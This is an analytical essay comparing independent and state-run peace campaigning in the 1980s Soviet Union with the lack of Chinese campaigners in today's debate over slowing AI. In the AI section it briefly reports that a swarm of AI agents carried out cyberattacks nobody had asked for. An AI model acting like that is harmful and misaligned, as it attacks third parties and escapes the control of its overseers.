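# Independent peace activism in the Soviet bloc and its absence from China's AI debate

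## Why campaigners for restraint are asked about the other side

Mainly in the 1980s, small groups of citizens in the Soviet bloc campaigned against nuclear weapons without their governments' permission. The Soviet Union had a state body for peace campaigning, the Soviet Peace Committee, and the authorities treated such work outside it as an offence. The best-known independent group, the Moscow Trust Group, announced itself in June 1982, and its members faced harassment, prison and exile. The group mattered to Western campaigners for disarmament because they were repeatedly asked why nobody was protesting on the Soviet side. People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) are now asked the same question about China, where no independent group campaigns publicly for a slowdown.

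Campaigners for restraint are asked about the other side because of the adversary objection, the argument that restraint at home only helps a rival that will not restrain itself. An obvious reply is to point to a counterpart, a person or group inside the rival state who publicly asks for restraint there too. The strength of that reply depends on what the counterpart is supposed to achieve.

### The missiles and the marches

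In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile with several warheads and the range to threaten Western Europe. NATO had no land-based missiles of that range. On 12 December 1979 its foreign and defence ministers decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe: 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with a single warhead. In its communiqué, NATO (1979) tied the new missiles to an offer of arms talks and promised to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads. Deployment would start in 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying the SS-20 by then.

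The decision set off the largest protests Western Europe had seen in decades. Burke's *European Nuclear Disarmament* (2004) is a study of the British group of that name (END), which sought contacts between citizens of both blocs. Burke treats the decision as the main cause of the movements, along with worsening relations between the blocs and a sense that Washington was growing more belligerent. Time's *Mitterrand backs a strong military in tandem with U.S. policy* estimated the crowds at the early marches at about 200,000 in Brussels, almost as many in London, another 200,000 in Rome and only 40,000 in Paris. In *The Peace Movement and European Socialism*, Magri, who had helped build the movement, called the demonstrations in Bonn, London, Brussels and Rome the biggest on any issue since the war. In December 1982, 30,000 women encircled Greenham Common, an English air base that was to receive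 cruise missiles. Millions marched in the third week of October 1983, according to EBSCO's *Europeans Demonstrate Against Nuclear Weapons*, but NATO still deployed the missiles.

Most of these groups opposed the nuclear weapons of both sides. But, as Burke points out, they aimed their campaigning mostly at their own governments, because those governments had taken the decision they disliked. So their campaigning was one-sided more in effect than in aim, because a march in Bonn could lose a West German government votes, while no march could do that to the Soviet leadership.

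Politicians raised the point in two forms. According to CVCE's *The Euromissile crisis*, President François Mitterrand of France remarked in Brussels in October 1983 that pacifism was in the West while "the Euromissiles are in the East", which he considered an unequal relationship. Ronald Reagan had made a stronger claim that March, when he attacked proposals to freeze both arsenals at their current size. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes him calling a freeze "a very dangerous fraud" that would reward the Soviet build-up and remove any reason for Moscow to negotiate seriously in Geneva. A visible peace movement in Moscow would have partly answered Mitterrand's objection, but it would have answered Reagan's only if it could also change what the Soviet government did.

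Even sympathetic Westerners asked about the Soviet side. *Squashing the peaceniks* (Nahaylo, 1983) describes a debate that a Soviet weekly printed in August 1983, in which the British academic Gabriel Horn asked where the Greenham Common of the Soviet Union was. Yevgeny Primakov, the first deputy chairman of the Soviet Peace Committee, answered that the Soviet government already wanted what the peace movement wanted, so a Soviet peace movement could not mean a struggle against government policy.

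### The same objection about China

In the AI debate, the objection has shaped even the proposals for restraint. The position of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has changed but still includes the objection. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he imagined the United States having a two-year lead over China and using perhaps six months of it to make its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, he saw no good options. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei thought a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on without the democracies.

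By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slowdown, a deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies develop frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His plan has three steps. Companies admit outside evaluators who work among their staff, then companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the third step involves China directly, but China also limits the first two because, as Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?*, the plan allows democracies to slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist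 Party.

Calls for a pause, meaning a complete but temporary halt, directly face the objection that the other side might not stop. On 6 December 2026 Amodei wrote that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as rating the chance of China joining "very low", "but we should try".

Free Beacon's opinion article *The Perils of Pausing AI* puts the objection more bluntly, using the Cold War phrase: "Unilateral disarmament does not work." Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a discussion among the think tank's experts, raises the same objection in its title. The Chinese side called the slowdown proposal itself a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

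The strength of the objection depends on how much a lead in AI matters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of American policy to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. If that is right, a slowdown even slightly longer than the lead could be ruinous. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead would be so decisive. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts, and points out that drones also need factories, minerals and trained engineers. On his view, the United States might survive a modest loss of ground, and less would depend on guessing right about Beijing.

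### What a counterpart could do

The case for wanting a counterpart can be set out in four steps:

1. Restraint by one side is worth having only if the rival restrains itself too.
2. Outsiders cannot settle whether it will by taking the rival government's word.
3. Someone inside the rival state who publicly asks for restraint there either shows that the rival might restrain itself or makes it more likely to.
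4. So campaigners who can point to such a person have an answer to the adversary objection, and campaigners who cannot are short of one.

Step 1 is too strong. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if the others do not follow, with its staff working on alignment and products in the meantime. Such a pause risks losing a limited amount of ground. A company also avoids one disaster, whatever its rivals do, if it avoids loss of control by not building an AI system that people can no longer correct or stop. The practical worry, according to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai of an Anthropic report on pausing, is that a laboratory that halts while its competitors advance falls behind without achieving its wider safety aims. A fairer version of step 1 is that restraint beyond some point needs the rival to join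 in, which is still enough to make people ask about the rival.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which joins two claims with "or", one about evidence and one about influence. A man in prison for his opinions may be excellent evidence but have no influence. Campaigners have also wanted things from people on the other side that step 3 leaves out. It helps to separate four jobs those people might do.

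A counterpart in the rival country can help campaigners answer the charge of one-sidedness at home, because they can name and quote someone there who is asking for the same thing. A counterpart can also provide evidence of the rival's intentions, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust an agreement. They might also influence the rival government, by argument in private or pressure in public. And they can carry information across the border, such as a technical account of a danger or a correction of what each side believes about the other's plans. A scientist at a conference can do this without anyone in her own country thinking of her as a campaigner.

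### Five tests

Whether a person or group can do any of these jobs depends on five things, which are the same for Soviet physicists, East European pacifists and Chinese computer scientists.

*Independence* depends on whether the state or ruling party founded, funds, staffs or directs the group or, for an individual, on who can dismiss or silence them. *Willingness to criticise one's own government* means objecting to one's own side's weapons, laboratories or policy. General remarks about peace or safety do not count, nor does criticism of the other country. *Visibility abroad* means that people in the other country can find out who is speaking and what they said. *Personal loss or risk* covers what the speaker has lost or knowingly put at risk, such as a job, a home in the capital, or liberty. *Access to decision-makers* means a real chance to present a view to them.

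None of these jobs requires all five qualities. Answering critics at home takes independence, criticism of one's own government and visibility, while access hardly matters. Influencing the rival government requires access above all, or enough public support to do without it. An official delegate can carry information across the border if the delegate knows something and is allowed to say it. Evidence of intentions depends on criticism of one's own government and personal sacrifice, because anybody could make a statement that requires no sacrifice.

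Independence and access to decision-makers are hard to combine, especially in a one-party state. The state controls the posts, institutes and committees through which a person reaches a minister, and it can take them away. People who keep such posts do so with official consent, which gives foreigners a reason to discount what they say, while people without one can speak freely but seldom reach anyone who makes decisions. Nahaylo reports that the Moscow Trust Group asked for official recognition and that the authorities told its members to work inside the Peace Committee. Joining would have given them a place in the system but ended the independence that made them interesting to Western campaigners.

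Democracies have a milder form of the same conflict. Their ministers also listen more readily to insiders, but an American scientist who resigns a government post in protest can usually keep talking to newspapers and Congress. Closed systems also make partial exceptions, chiefly by tolerating awkward opinions from people whose skills the state badly needs.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how differently these people count as evidence. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival government would honour an agreement on mutual restraint. The observer then sees one of three things and asks how likely it would be if the government would honour the agreement, and how likely if it would not.

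| What the observer sees | Likelihood if the rival would honour restraint | Likelihood if it would not | Revised chance that it would |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official peace statement | 95% | 85% | about 32% |
| An insider contradicts the official line and keeps the post | 40% | 10% | about 63% |
| A dissenter speaks out and the state punishes them | 20% | 30% | about 22% |

The chance that the rival is trustworthy and the insider speaks and survives is 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.12. The chance that the rival is untrustworthy and the insider still speaks and survives is 0.70 × 0.10, or 0.07. If the insider does speak and survive, the probability that the rival is trustworthy therefore rises from 30% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.07), or about 63%.

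A government would issue the official statement either way, so it barely changes the estimate. The insider's statement changes it a great deal because the insider took a risk by speaking and the government tolerated it.

A Soviet dissenter's willingness to be punished for her views is good evidence that she is sincere, so Western campaigners can point to her as an ally in Moscow. But campaigners are asked what her government will do, and their critics can cite her arrest as a reason to distrust it.

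These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If a government that meant to cheat had a 30% chance, rather than 10%, of letting a tame critic keep a post for show, hearing from the insider would raise the estimate only to about 36%. With the numbers in the table, hearing from no such insider lowers the estimate from 30% to about 22%. In a country where almost nobody dares to speak, and the chance of hearing from an insider is, say, 5% if the government is trustworthy and 2% if it is not, silence lowers the estimate only to about 29%. An observer therefore learns least from the absence of a counterpart in the places where speaking is most dangerous.

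### Agreement without a movement

The main objection to looking for counterparts is that leaders can agree on restraint without a peace movement in the rival country. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to abolish the SS-20s, the Pershing IIs and the ground-launched cruise missiles, although no mass movement had marched against the SS-20 in Moscow.

AI diplomacy has started in the same way, from the top, and none of the approaches described here requires a Chinese campaigner. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that American and Chinese delegations discussed AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed China's interest to the American lead. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to go further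 and use a dialogue planned for September to discuss moderating the speed of AI development. In Amodei's "more realistic" scenario, as Reuters describes it, democracies slow down and constrain China with export and security controls, while China limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

This is a good objection to the claim that a counterpart must influence the rival government before restraint is possible. Such influence is not a precondition, but it may still help, since a government might move sooner if its own scientists are alarmed.

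Campaigners still have to answer critics at home when governments are negotiating. Reagan and Mitterrand made their complaints while American and Soviet negotiators were meeting in Geneva, so the talks did not stop people from asking about the other side. Negotiators also need to know what the other side's experts are afraid of, so it still helps to have people who can carry that information. Evidence of the other side's intentions matters more when an agreement is harder to check. Inspectors can count missiles, which leaves less to guess about motives, but AI offers nothing so easy to count. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

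## The Soviet Peace Committee, a state body that campaigned for peace

Primakov was speaking for the Soviet Peace Committee, a state-sponsored body that campaigned for peace in line with government policy. It began in August 1949 at a conference of "partisans of peace". By the early 1980s, Nahaylo notes, its official membership was 80 million, close to a third of the Soviet population.

Abroad, the committee worked through the World Peace Council, an international federation that communist parties had set up at about the same time. The council's first big campaign, the Stockholm appeal of March 1950, demanded a ban on atomic weapons under strict international control and declared that the first government to use one would be a war criminal. But the United States was then well ahead in atomic weapons, so it would have lost much more from a ban than the Soviet Union would have.

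### Who ran it

Romerstein, in *The World Peace Council and Soviet "Active Measures"*, traces control of the council to the International Department of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. He worked for the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives and was openly hostile to the council, so his account needs support from other sources, some of which comes from the party's own files.

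The Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU and Peace Propaganda* lists Central Committee papers, mostly from the Secretariat, which handled the party's daily business. In November 1979 the Secretariat dealt with transport for 400 of the Soviet Peace Committee's foreign delegates. On 8 April 1980 it considered the committee's request for permission to renovate its building, at a cost of 700,000 roubles. A fifteen-page file from July 1980 concerns whether to send a committee delegation to a disarmament conference in Japan. Other entries concern money for the World Peace Council.

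The building request is limited evidence of the committee's dependence on the party, because other Soviet organisations also had to ask permission. A week earlier, the Soviet committee for Pugwash, a series of international scientific conferences on arms, had asked permission to pay its dues. The trip to Japan is better evidence, because a committee that needed the party's consent to attend a conference could hardly criticise the party's missiles there.

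Tair Tairov, a professor of international law, represented the committee at the World Peace Council's Helsinki headquarters from 1979 to 1986. In *An Interview with Tair Tairov* (Finnish Peace Union, 2020), he recalled that the Central Committee had offered him the job and that he had refused twice before accepting reluctantly. On visits to Moscow he reported to Primakov. Yuri Zhukov, who became the Peace Committee's chairman in 1982, later wanted to replace him and raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. According to Zhukov's aide, Andropov replied, "Don't touch Tairov." Tairov told these stories to old friends more than thirty years later, and the foreword calls them his subjective version. But he was proud of his independence, so he had little reason to invent the party's role in his appointment.

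### Western weapons and Soviet tests

The committee campaigned against Western wars and weapons but did not condemn similar conduct by the Soviet Union or its allies. The World Peace Council did the same. In 1956 it condemned the attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal but not the Soviet invasion of Hungary, and when the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric nuclear tests in 1961, the council issued a statement justifying them.

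Foreigners who raised those tests in Moscow met resistance. In October 1961 thirty Western peace marchers reached Red Square after crossing Europe, and committee members handled the arrangements. *Moscow Students In Demonstration*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, describes their visit to Moscow University, where their spokesman got only 15 minutes of an hour-long meeting. A young West German then told his hosts that by backing their government's tests they were taking the same position as officials in the West. The professors tried to close the meeting, and their students clashed with them.

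In July 1962 the World Peace Council held a disarmament congress in Moscow. Marx Memorial Library's *World Congress on General Disarmament and Peace*, a sympathetic account, links the choice of subject to renewed nuclear tests around the world. Some delegates came from non-aligned groups, which opposed the nuclear weapons of both blocs. The Soviet Peace Committee objected strongly when foreigners criticised Soviet testing, and threatened to deport activists who wanted to hand out leaflets.

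According to MayDay Rooms' *For Peace! Looking Inwards*, supporters of the Committee of 100, a British group that organised civil disobedience against nuclear weapons, distributed a leaflet in Moscow that year. The leaflet, the group's *Against all Bombs*, offered solidarity to Russian workers "over the heads of our rulers and yours", which an official committee could not have done.

The following January, more than thirty non-aligned organisations met in Oxford to discuss forming their own network. Marx Memorial Library's *The Oxford International Peace Conference* records that they pledged to oppose nuclear arms held "by all nations". Canon John Collins, a founder of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), had invited the World Peace Council to send observers, but the invitation was soon withdrawn. This quarrel was almost twenty years old when END appeared in 1980.

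### Primakov's argument

Primakov's answer to Gabriel Horn, that the Soviet state and the peace movement wanted the same thing, also served to justify the committee's behaviour. He argued that people in the West had to protest because their governments were preparing for a new war, whereas the Soviet government reflected "the true aspirations of the Soviet peoples".

This is partly right, because an independent group can agree with its government. A British disarmament campaign would have had little reason to march against a British government that was scrapping its missiles, and supporting that government would not have made the campaign a fraud.

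The argument fails because people who share a goal as broad as peace can still disagree about how to achieve it. Reagan made a similar claim about American supporters of a nuclear freeze. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, he says they are "saying the same thing I'm saying", since he too wanted fewer nuclear weapons. They thought his policy was the wrong way to achieve that, and they were free to tell him so. A Soviet citizen could also have believed that her government wanted peace and thought the SS-20 missile a bad way of pursuing it.

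Primakov's claim about Soviet aspirations was also impossible to check while the state punished people for contradicting it. The students who quarrelled with their professors in 1961 suggest that opinion was less uniform than he claimed. The Moscow Trust Group had stressed from the start that its aims coincided with the government's, which by Primakov's reasoning should have made it harmless. The authorities still called it "provocative, anti-social and unlawful" for wanting to exist outside the committee, so they evidently objected to its independence at least as much as to its opinions.

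### Zhukov's letters

In late 1982 Zhukov wrote to the heads of several Western groups, including the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation in Britain, whose director, Ken Coates, had helped write END's founding appeal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *West European and Soviet peace movements wage war of words*, Zhukov accused them of fuelling the cold war by opposing Soviet nuclear weapons as well as NATO's. He attacked their "concepts of equal responsibility" for the arms race and their preference for unofficial groups in Eastern Europe. He also complained that his committee would have no part in planning a large anti-nuclear meeting in West Berlin in May 1983.

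Coates answered on 1 February 1983. He objected to Zhukov's "crude attempts to present us as mere agents provocateurs" for the West, and added that the Soviet Union was now a great power and no longer a besieged island. He also argued that only a truly non-aligned movement could win enough public support in the West to fight the NATO missiles effectively. Claude Bourdet, who led a French disarmament group, answered the complaint about Berlin. Western groups had no role in organising Soviet meetings, he wrote, so the Soviet committee could come to Berlin as a participant or observer.

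Zhukov's committee took the same position with its own staff. Suomen Rauhanliitto quotes Tairov recalling that he proposed "No Nuclear weapons in Europe – East and West" as the slogan for a peace march in 1982. The committee's leaders told him that he was holding the United States and the Soviet Union equally responsible.

By the autumn of 1983 the NATO missiles were about to arrive and the committee was courting CND, which had sent a delegation to Moscow. The committee's president, Yuri Zhukov, proposed that the two organisations work together against the deployment, and compared a peace rally in Moscow with the demonstrations in Western Europe (*Letter, Yuri Zhukov to Members of the CND*, 1983). Two weeks later his deputy, E. Silin, wrote to Bruce Kent, CND's general secretary, and put the Moscow crowd at 800,000 (*Letter, E. Silin, Deputy Chairman of the Soviet Peace Committee*, 1983).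 The archive holding the letter calls that figure highly exaggerated. In December, Zhukov wrote to Kent and blamed the new missiles for derailing the Geneva arms talks (*Letter, Yuri Zhukov, President of the Soviet Peace Committee, to Bruce Kent*, 1983).

Even an accurate count of the Moscow rally would not have helped CND much, because critics were asking who in Moscow opposed Soviet missiles. The rally, like the marches in London and Bonn, opposed Western ones.

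### How far Moscow steered the Western campaigns

Reagan told reporters in November 1982 that there was "plenty of evidence" of foreign involvement in the American peace movement. He said foreign agents had helped to "instigate" it and keep it going, although he thought most of its supporters were sincere. In *The Peace Movement and the USSR* (1982), the exiled Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had already called the "struggle for peace" a cornerstone of Soviet foreign policy. He believed that the World Peace Council had coordinated the European marches of 1981 at a congress in Sofia in 1980.

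The party files listed by the Bukovsky Archive partly support him. In April 1980 the Secretariat considered further activities against the new NATO missiles, and in August it dealt with financial assistance for the Sofia congress. A paper from that November attributed growth in the international peace movement to the congress. But officials reporting to the people who had paid for the congress had a strong reason to say it had worked, and funding a congress in Sofia is very different from directing a march in Bonn.

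The best evidence on the United States is the testimony that Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of intelligence, gave to a House committee in July 1982. William Clark, the national security adviser, sent Reagan extracts in a memorandum, which is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). O'Malley testified that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had secretly passed money to the American Communist Party. Party members held the key posts in the US Peace Council, the World Peace Council's American branch, which had helped to plan a demonstration of some 500,000 people in New York that June. But O'Malley would not credit the Soviet-backed groups with the large turnout. Time's *The KGB* reports his broader judgement, which Clark's extracts omit, that the KGB had not so far manipulated the American movement "significantly".

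Five weeks before Reagan made his accusation, the CIA's director, William Casey, had sent Clark at the White House an assessment of a similar article in Reader's Digest. In *John Barron's Article in Reader's Digest*, Casey (1982) called the article "generally accurate but somewhat exaggerated". He thought Soviet efforts were an important reason European opinion had turned against American weapons so fast. But he added that the peace movement had "strong indigenous roots" and would probably have kept impressive, if reduced, momentum without Soviet efforts.

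Randall Forsberg, a founder of the freeze campaign, answered the article in detail. The article had linked the campaign's founding conference in March 1981 to a speech the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave a month earlier, but the campaign's founding document dated from April 1980. The two Soviet guests at the conference spoke in public and were unenthusiastic about a freeze.

The KGB tried to buy influence in Western Europe. The Danish Ministry of Justice said the KGB had promised a Danish writer money for newspaper advertisements calling for a nuclear-free Scandinavia, and Norway expelled a suspected agent who had offered bribes for letters to newspapers against the missiles. An unnamed State Department official told Time that Moscow might have spent as much as $600 million on its peace campaign, but even if that figure was right, it is little evidence of what the money achieved. Western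 intelligence experts thought the European movement probably was not Soviet-inspired, though they feared Moscow had given it extra momentum. Evidence from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, pointed to little effective contact between the KGB and the British movement.

In 1981 Tairov telephoned Eva Nordland, a Norwegian campaigner, and by his account they planned a women's peace march from Copenhagen to Paris. So a Soviet official did help to start one of the best-known protests of that year. But the East German and French communist parties opposed the march, and the French party's newspaper would not report it. A counsellor at the Soviet embassy in Paris balked at sending Tairov's cable predicting that millions would demonstrate that autumn. These reactions make it less likely that Moscow directed the march.

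On this evidence, Moscow funded friendly organisations and probably made some protests bigger. There is no good evidence that it controlled the mass campaigns. The freeze campaign and END both asked for things the Soviet leadership did not want.

### How the committee harmed the campaigns it praised

The accusation of Soviet control hurt Western campaigners even where it was false, and the committee's attention made it easier to believe. Their opponents could quote a warm letter from Moscow against them. Campaigners looked naive if they visited the committee, but if they refused to deal with it they gave up contact with the main Soviet body that was allowed to talk to them. If they had criticised only NATO, as Zhukov wanted, they would have lost the public support that Coates was trying to protect.

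The Soviet leadership may also have misread the marches. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the Soviet negotiator in Geneva, later wrote that his side was not interested in a compromise because it expected Western peace movements to force the Americans to give in. If he was right, Reagan had a point that a freeze would remove Moscow's reason to negotiate, though he was wrong about who was behind the campaign. If the Soviet committee had been free to report that most Western campaigners also wanted the SS-20s gone, it might have corrected the leadership's mistake.

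### The five tests, before and after 1987

Under Zhukov the committee was not independent, did not criticize its own government, and its members took no personal risk. It was highly visible abroad and had excellent access to the Soviet leadership, since Zhukov, its chairman, sat on the Central Committee and could call on Andropov. On the visit that Tairov describes, Zhukov reported that the marches were going well and asked for Tairov's removal.

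Tairov was also a state employee, but he was more willing to criticise the Soviet Union. He told Primakov in private that nobody would trust the country after it invaded Afghanistan, and he admitted at a public meeting in Stockholm in 1981 that it violated human rights. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Tairov that he read his cables from Helsinki. Tairov believed that one of them had persuaded Gorbachev to suspend nuclear tests, because the announcement came the next day. This was more likely a coincidence, as governments seldom settle such a policy overnight. Tairov kept his access for more than six years despite his criticisms. He lost his post in early 1986, after he left a meeting in Stockholm with a fever and someone reported that he might be defecting. Moscow ordered him home within 72 hours.

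Genrikh Borovik replaced Zhukov as chairman in 1987, and the committee became more open. Its magazine, which had reliably published propaganda, eventually covered the death penalty, totalitarianism and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn. By then Soviet citizens could also campaign outside the committee. Tairov started a foundation that let new independent groups use its legal status and bank account. A committee official complained that Tairov had imported the "anti-Soviet slogan" of civil society.

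Many of Eastern Europe's official peace committees eventually joined END, but the Soviet one still would not work with it on equal terms. In August 1991 END held its convention in Moscow. Tairov chaired it, and about 600 foreigners took part. According to Suomen Rauhanliitto, Tairov said that the Peace Committee had refused to join the preparatory committee and explained that it was jealous, though he was speaking as a rival. The convention closed on 17 August, two days before the attempted coup against Gorbachev. The Soviet Peace Committee did not outlast the Soviet Union, which broke up that December.

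## The Moscow Trust Group, 1982 to 1989

On 4 June 1982 eleven people told Western reporters in Moscow that they had founded an independent peace group. They met in the flat of Sergei Batovrin, a 25-year-old artist. Batovrin was the son of a Soviet diplomat and had spent some of his schooldays in New York. The founders had invited the reporters by word of mouth to avoid using the telephone. The group called itself the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA, and its emblem combined the Western ban-the-bomb sign with the dove of the official peace committee.

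Much of the evidence about them comes from their own papers, which the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, an American government body, published in translation as *Documents of the Soviet Groups to Establish Trust* (1984). The first appeal names only ten of the eleven founders. Besides Batovrin, they were three physicists, two mathematicians, two engineers, a physician and L. A. Ostrovskaya, whose occupation the list omits. The eleventh was probably Mikhail Ostrovsky, a dental technician. *The New Yorker* counted him among the founders in an interview reprinted in Stead and Grunberg's *Moscow Independent Peace Group* (1982). By 8 July seven more people had joined, including the geographers Yuri Medvedkov and his wife Olga Medvedkova, the physicist Valery Godyak, the mathematician Mark Reitman and a young literature teacher, Oleg Radzinsky.

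Members gave two accounts of how the group began. The first, which the group wrote in October 1982, traces it to an unofficial seminar of Moscow intellectuals in the spring of 1980. They discussed mass psychology, parapsychology and eventually war, and devised an "index of hostility" for newspaper articles and politicians' speeches. Two of the group's researchers later found that the language of Pravda, the party newspaper, had become much more hostile just before Poland declared martial law in December 1981, though mostly in articles about other subjects, such as China. In the second account, Ostrovsky remembered a circle of friends, some of them former hippies, who met at Batovrin's flat and talked more and more about war. Both accounts may be right, because the founders included scientists as well as Batovrin's friends.

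### What the group proposed

The founders assumed that both governments wanted peace but thought political interests made it hard for politicians to be objective about disarmament. They therefore asked for four-sided talks, with ordinary Soviet and American citizens joining the two governments as equals. Anybody could write a proposal and send it to both governments and to independent peace groups. Joint groups of Soviet and American citizens would pick the most realistic proposals and publicise them. Scientists would also analyse them and work out a single mathematical method for comparing the two arsenals.

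The boldest idea in the appeal was a bulletin on disarmament that both governments would guarantee to distribute. It would carry documents from the arms talks and uncensored material from independent peace groups. The appeal treated the two governments alike, but some of its proposals would have required much more of the Soviet one. The bulletin, for example, would have been a large concession in the Soviet Union, where the state decided what people could print.

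By the end of June the group had collected 27 further proposals from Soviet citizens. The best known was for Soviet and American families, including those of political leaders, to exchange children during the school holidays, on the theory that nobody would launch missiles at his own child. Another was for joint television debates in which viewers in one country could telephone questions to politicians in the other. Others were for a Soviet-American marriage bureau, an independent polling commission and a ban on war toys. One was for cheaper telephone calls abroad, since a minute cost the average Soviet worker seven hours' pay.

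Reitman admitted that some of these ideas were trivial, but thought trivial ideas were easier to carry out. The group rejected some ideas, including one correspondent's proposal that each side give half of its weapons to the other.

In its first week the group also asked the American and Soviet governments to stop nuclear tests and asked the city council to declare Moscow a nuclear-free zone. In January 1983 Batovrin called for dissolving both NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and opposed new intercontinental missiles on either side. That May the group proposed a two-year freeze on both countries' nuclear stockpiles in Europe while they worked on building trust. The freeze would have stopped the NATO missiles before they arrived and left the existing Soviet SS-20s in place. Reagan's objection to a freeze applied to this proposal too, even though the group was in Moscow.

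### Why it spoke of trust

The members chose their words partly because of the law. In a 1983 letter to a friend, Reitman explained that Soviet law forbade any appeal to weaken the country's military power, with penalties up to death, and that the group had therefore chosen "a most innocent goal". He also knew of a 1932 regulation against organisations that defended political or economic rights, and replied that the group had no political aims. Members liked to cite Article 69 of the Soviet constitution, which made strengthening peace a citizen's duty.

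They also seem to have believed in trust for its own sake. Batovrin argued that the nuclear threat came from bad relations between the two countries, so looking for a guilty side was pointless. Others distinguished between what experts and ordinary people could usefully do. An account from October 1982 observed that a housewife could not advise on which missiles to scrap, but she could write to an American. It predicted that if enough people did so, spending on weapons would look absurd and the experts would quickly agree. This was optimistic, because neither government could have learned from friendly letters how many missiles the other had.

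The members denied from the start that they were dissidents or anti-Soviet, as The Press' *K.G.B. clamps down on group* (1982) reported. They said they supported the government's peace policy and wanted to work alongside it. But after reaching New York that summer, Ostrovsky said that peace and human rights were inseparable in the Soviet Union, because people could press their leaders for peace only if they had the right to demonstrate. He still said that the founders had not seen themselves as a human rights movement. Their moderation was probably sincere, but nobody could test this while members risked a charge of treason for speaking more openly.

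### How the state responded

The police visited members' homes within five days. On 11 June three men forced their way into the flat of Vladimir Fleishgakker, an engineer, and took him to a prosecutor, who told him that the group's activities were provocative and illegal. The next day the authorities cut off Batovrin's telephone during a call from Boston and confined him to his flat for about a month. They also cut off the telephone of Sergei Rozenoer, a mathematician whose number the group had just advertised as a "peace line" for foreign callers. Fleishgakker spent 22 days under house arrest and missed a local election. When he complained that the police had held him at a station on polling day, the prosecutor's office answered that he had never been at the station.

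Scandinavian women on a peace march were due in Moscow that July, and the group hoped to meet them. On 16 July the police arrested Medvedkov and the physicist Yuri Khronopulo, and a judge sentenced them to 15 days for hooliganism. By their own account, a woman they didn't know had shoved Medvedkov at a bus stop and then shouted that he was molesting her, so they had gone to the police for help. The charge said the offence took place at noon, but they said they had been at the police station for half an hour by then. Soviet Peace Committee officials gave Stead and the marchers conflicting explanations, including that a professor had hit a bus conductor. Zhukov, the committee's chairman, telegraphed to END that nobody in the Soviet peace movement had ever been arrested, then added that these two were serving 15 days for beating a woman.

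On 20 July the KGB searched several flats and took a list of people who had signed the appeal. On 5 August it confiscated 88 anti-war paintings that Batovrin had hung in the Medvedkovs' flat for the anniversary of Hiroshima. The next day the police took him to a draft board for avoiding military service, though he was exempt, and then to a psychiatric hospital. Doctors gave him depressant drugs against his will. According to the group, the hospital's deputy chief physician told him that his peace work was a symptom of illness, since only the Soviet government could campaign for peace. The hospital released him in early September.

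On 26 October the KGB arrested Radzinsky. A month later the state news agency, TASS, issued an article in which its commentator Yuri Kornilov called the group a Trojan horse inside the peace movement. He described its members as criminals and swindlers and claimed they were sorry to have missed a massacre in Lebanon. The group replied that he might as well have accused them of building an American MX missile in a Moscow flat.

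Radzinsky waited almost a year for his trial. On 13 October 1983 a court convicted him of anti-Soviet agitation, mainly for a short story and an unfinished script that he had shown to his wife and his best friend. His former wife, her father and the friend testified against him. Another witness recalled what a girl in glasses had told him five years earlier about Radzinsky's opinions, though the girl did not remember it. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison and five years of internal exile.

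That day plain-clothes men seized several members who had come to support him outside the courthouse. The men drove four of the members, including Olga Medvedkova, around for hours and locked them in a police dormitory until the trial was over. On 8 December a prosecutor charged Medvedkova with beating a policeman during these events. She had an eight-year-old son and faced three years in a labour camp. Five other academics testified that the charge was false. The group believed she was really charged because of her leading role and a visit she had made to the official committee with British peace campaigners. She appealed for letters to the Kremlin before her trial, arguing that officials would find it harder to back down afterwards. In March 1984 the court convicted her but suspended the sentence.

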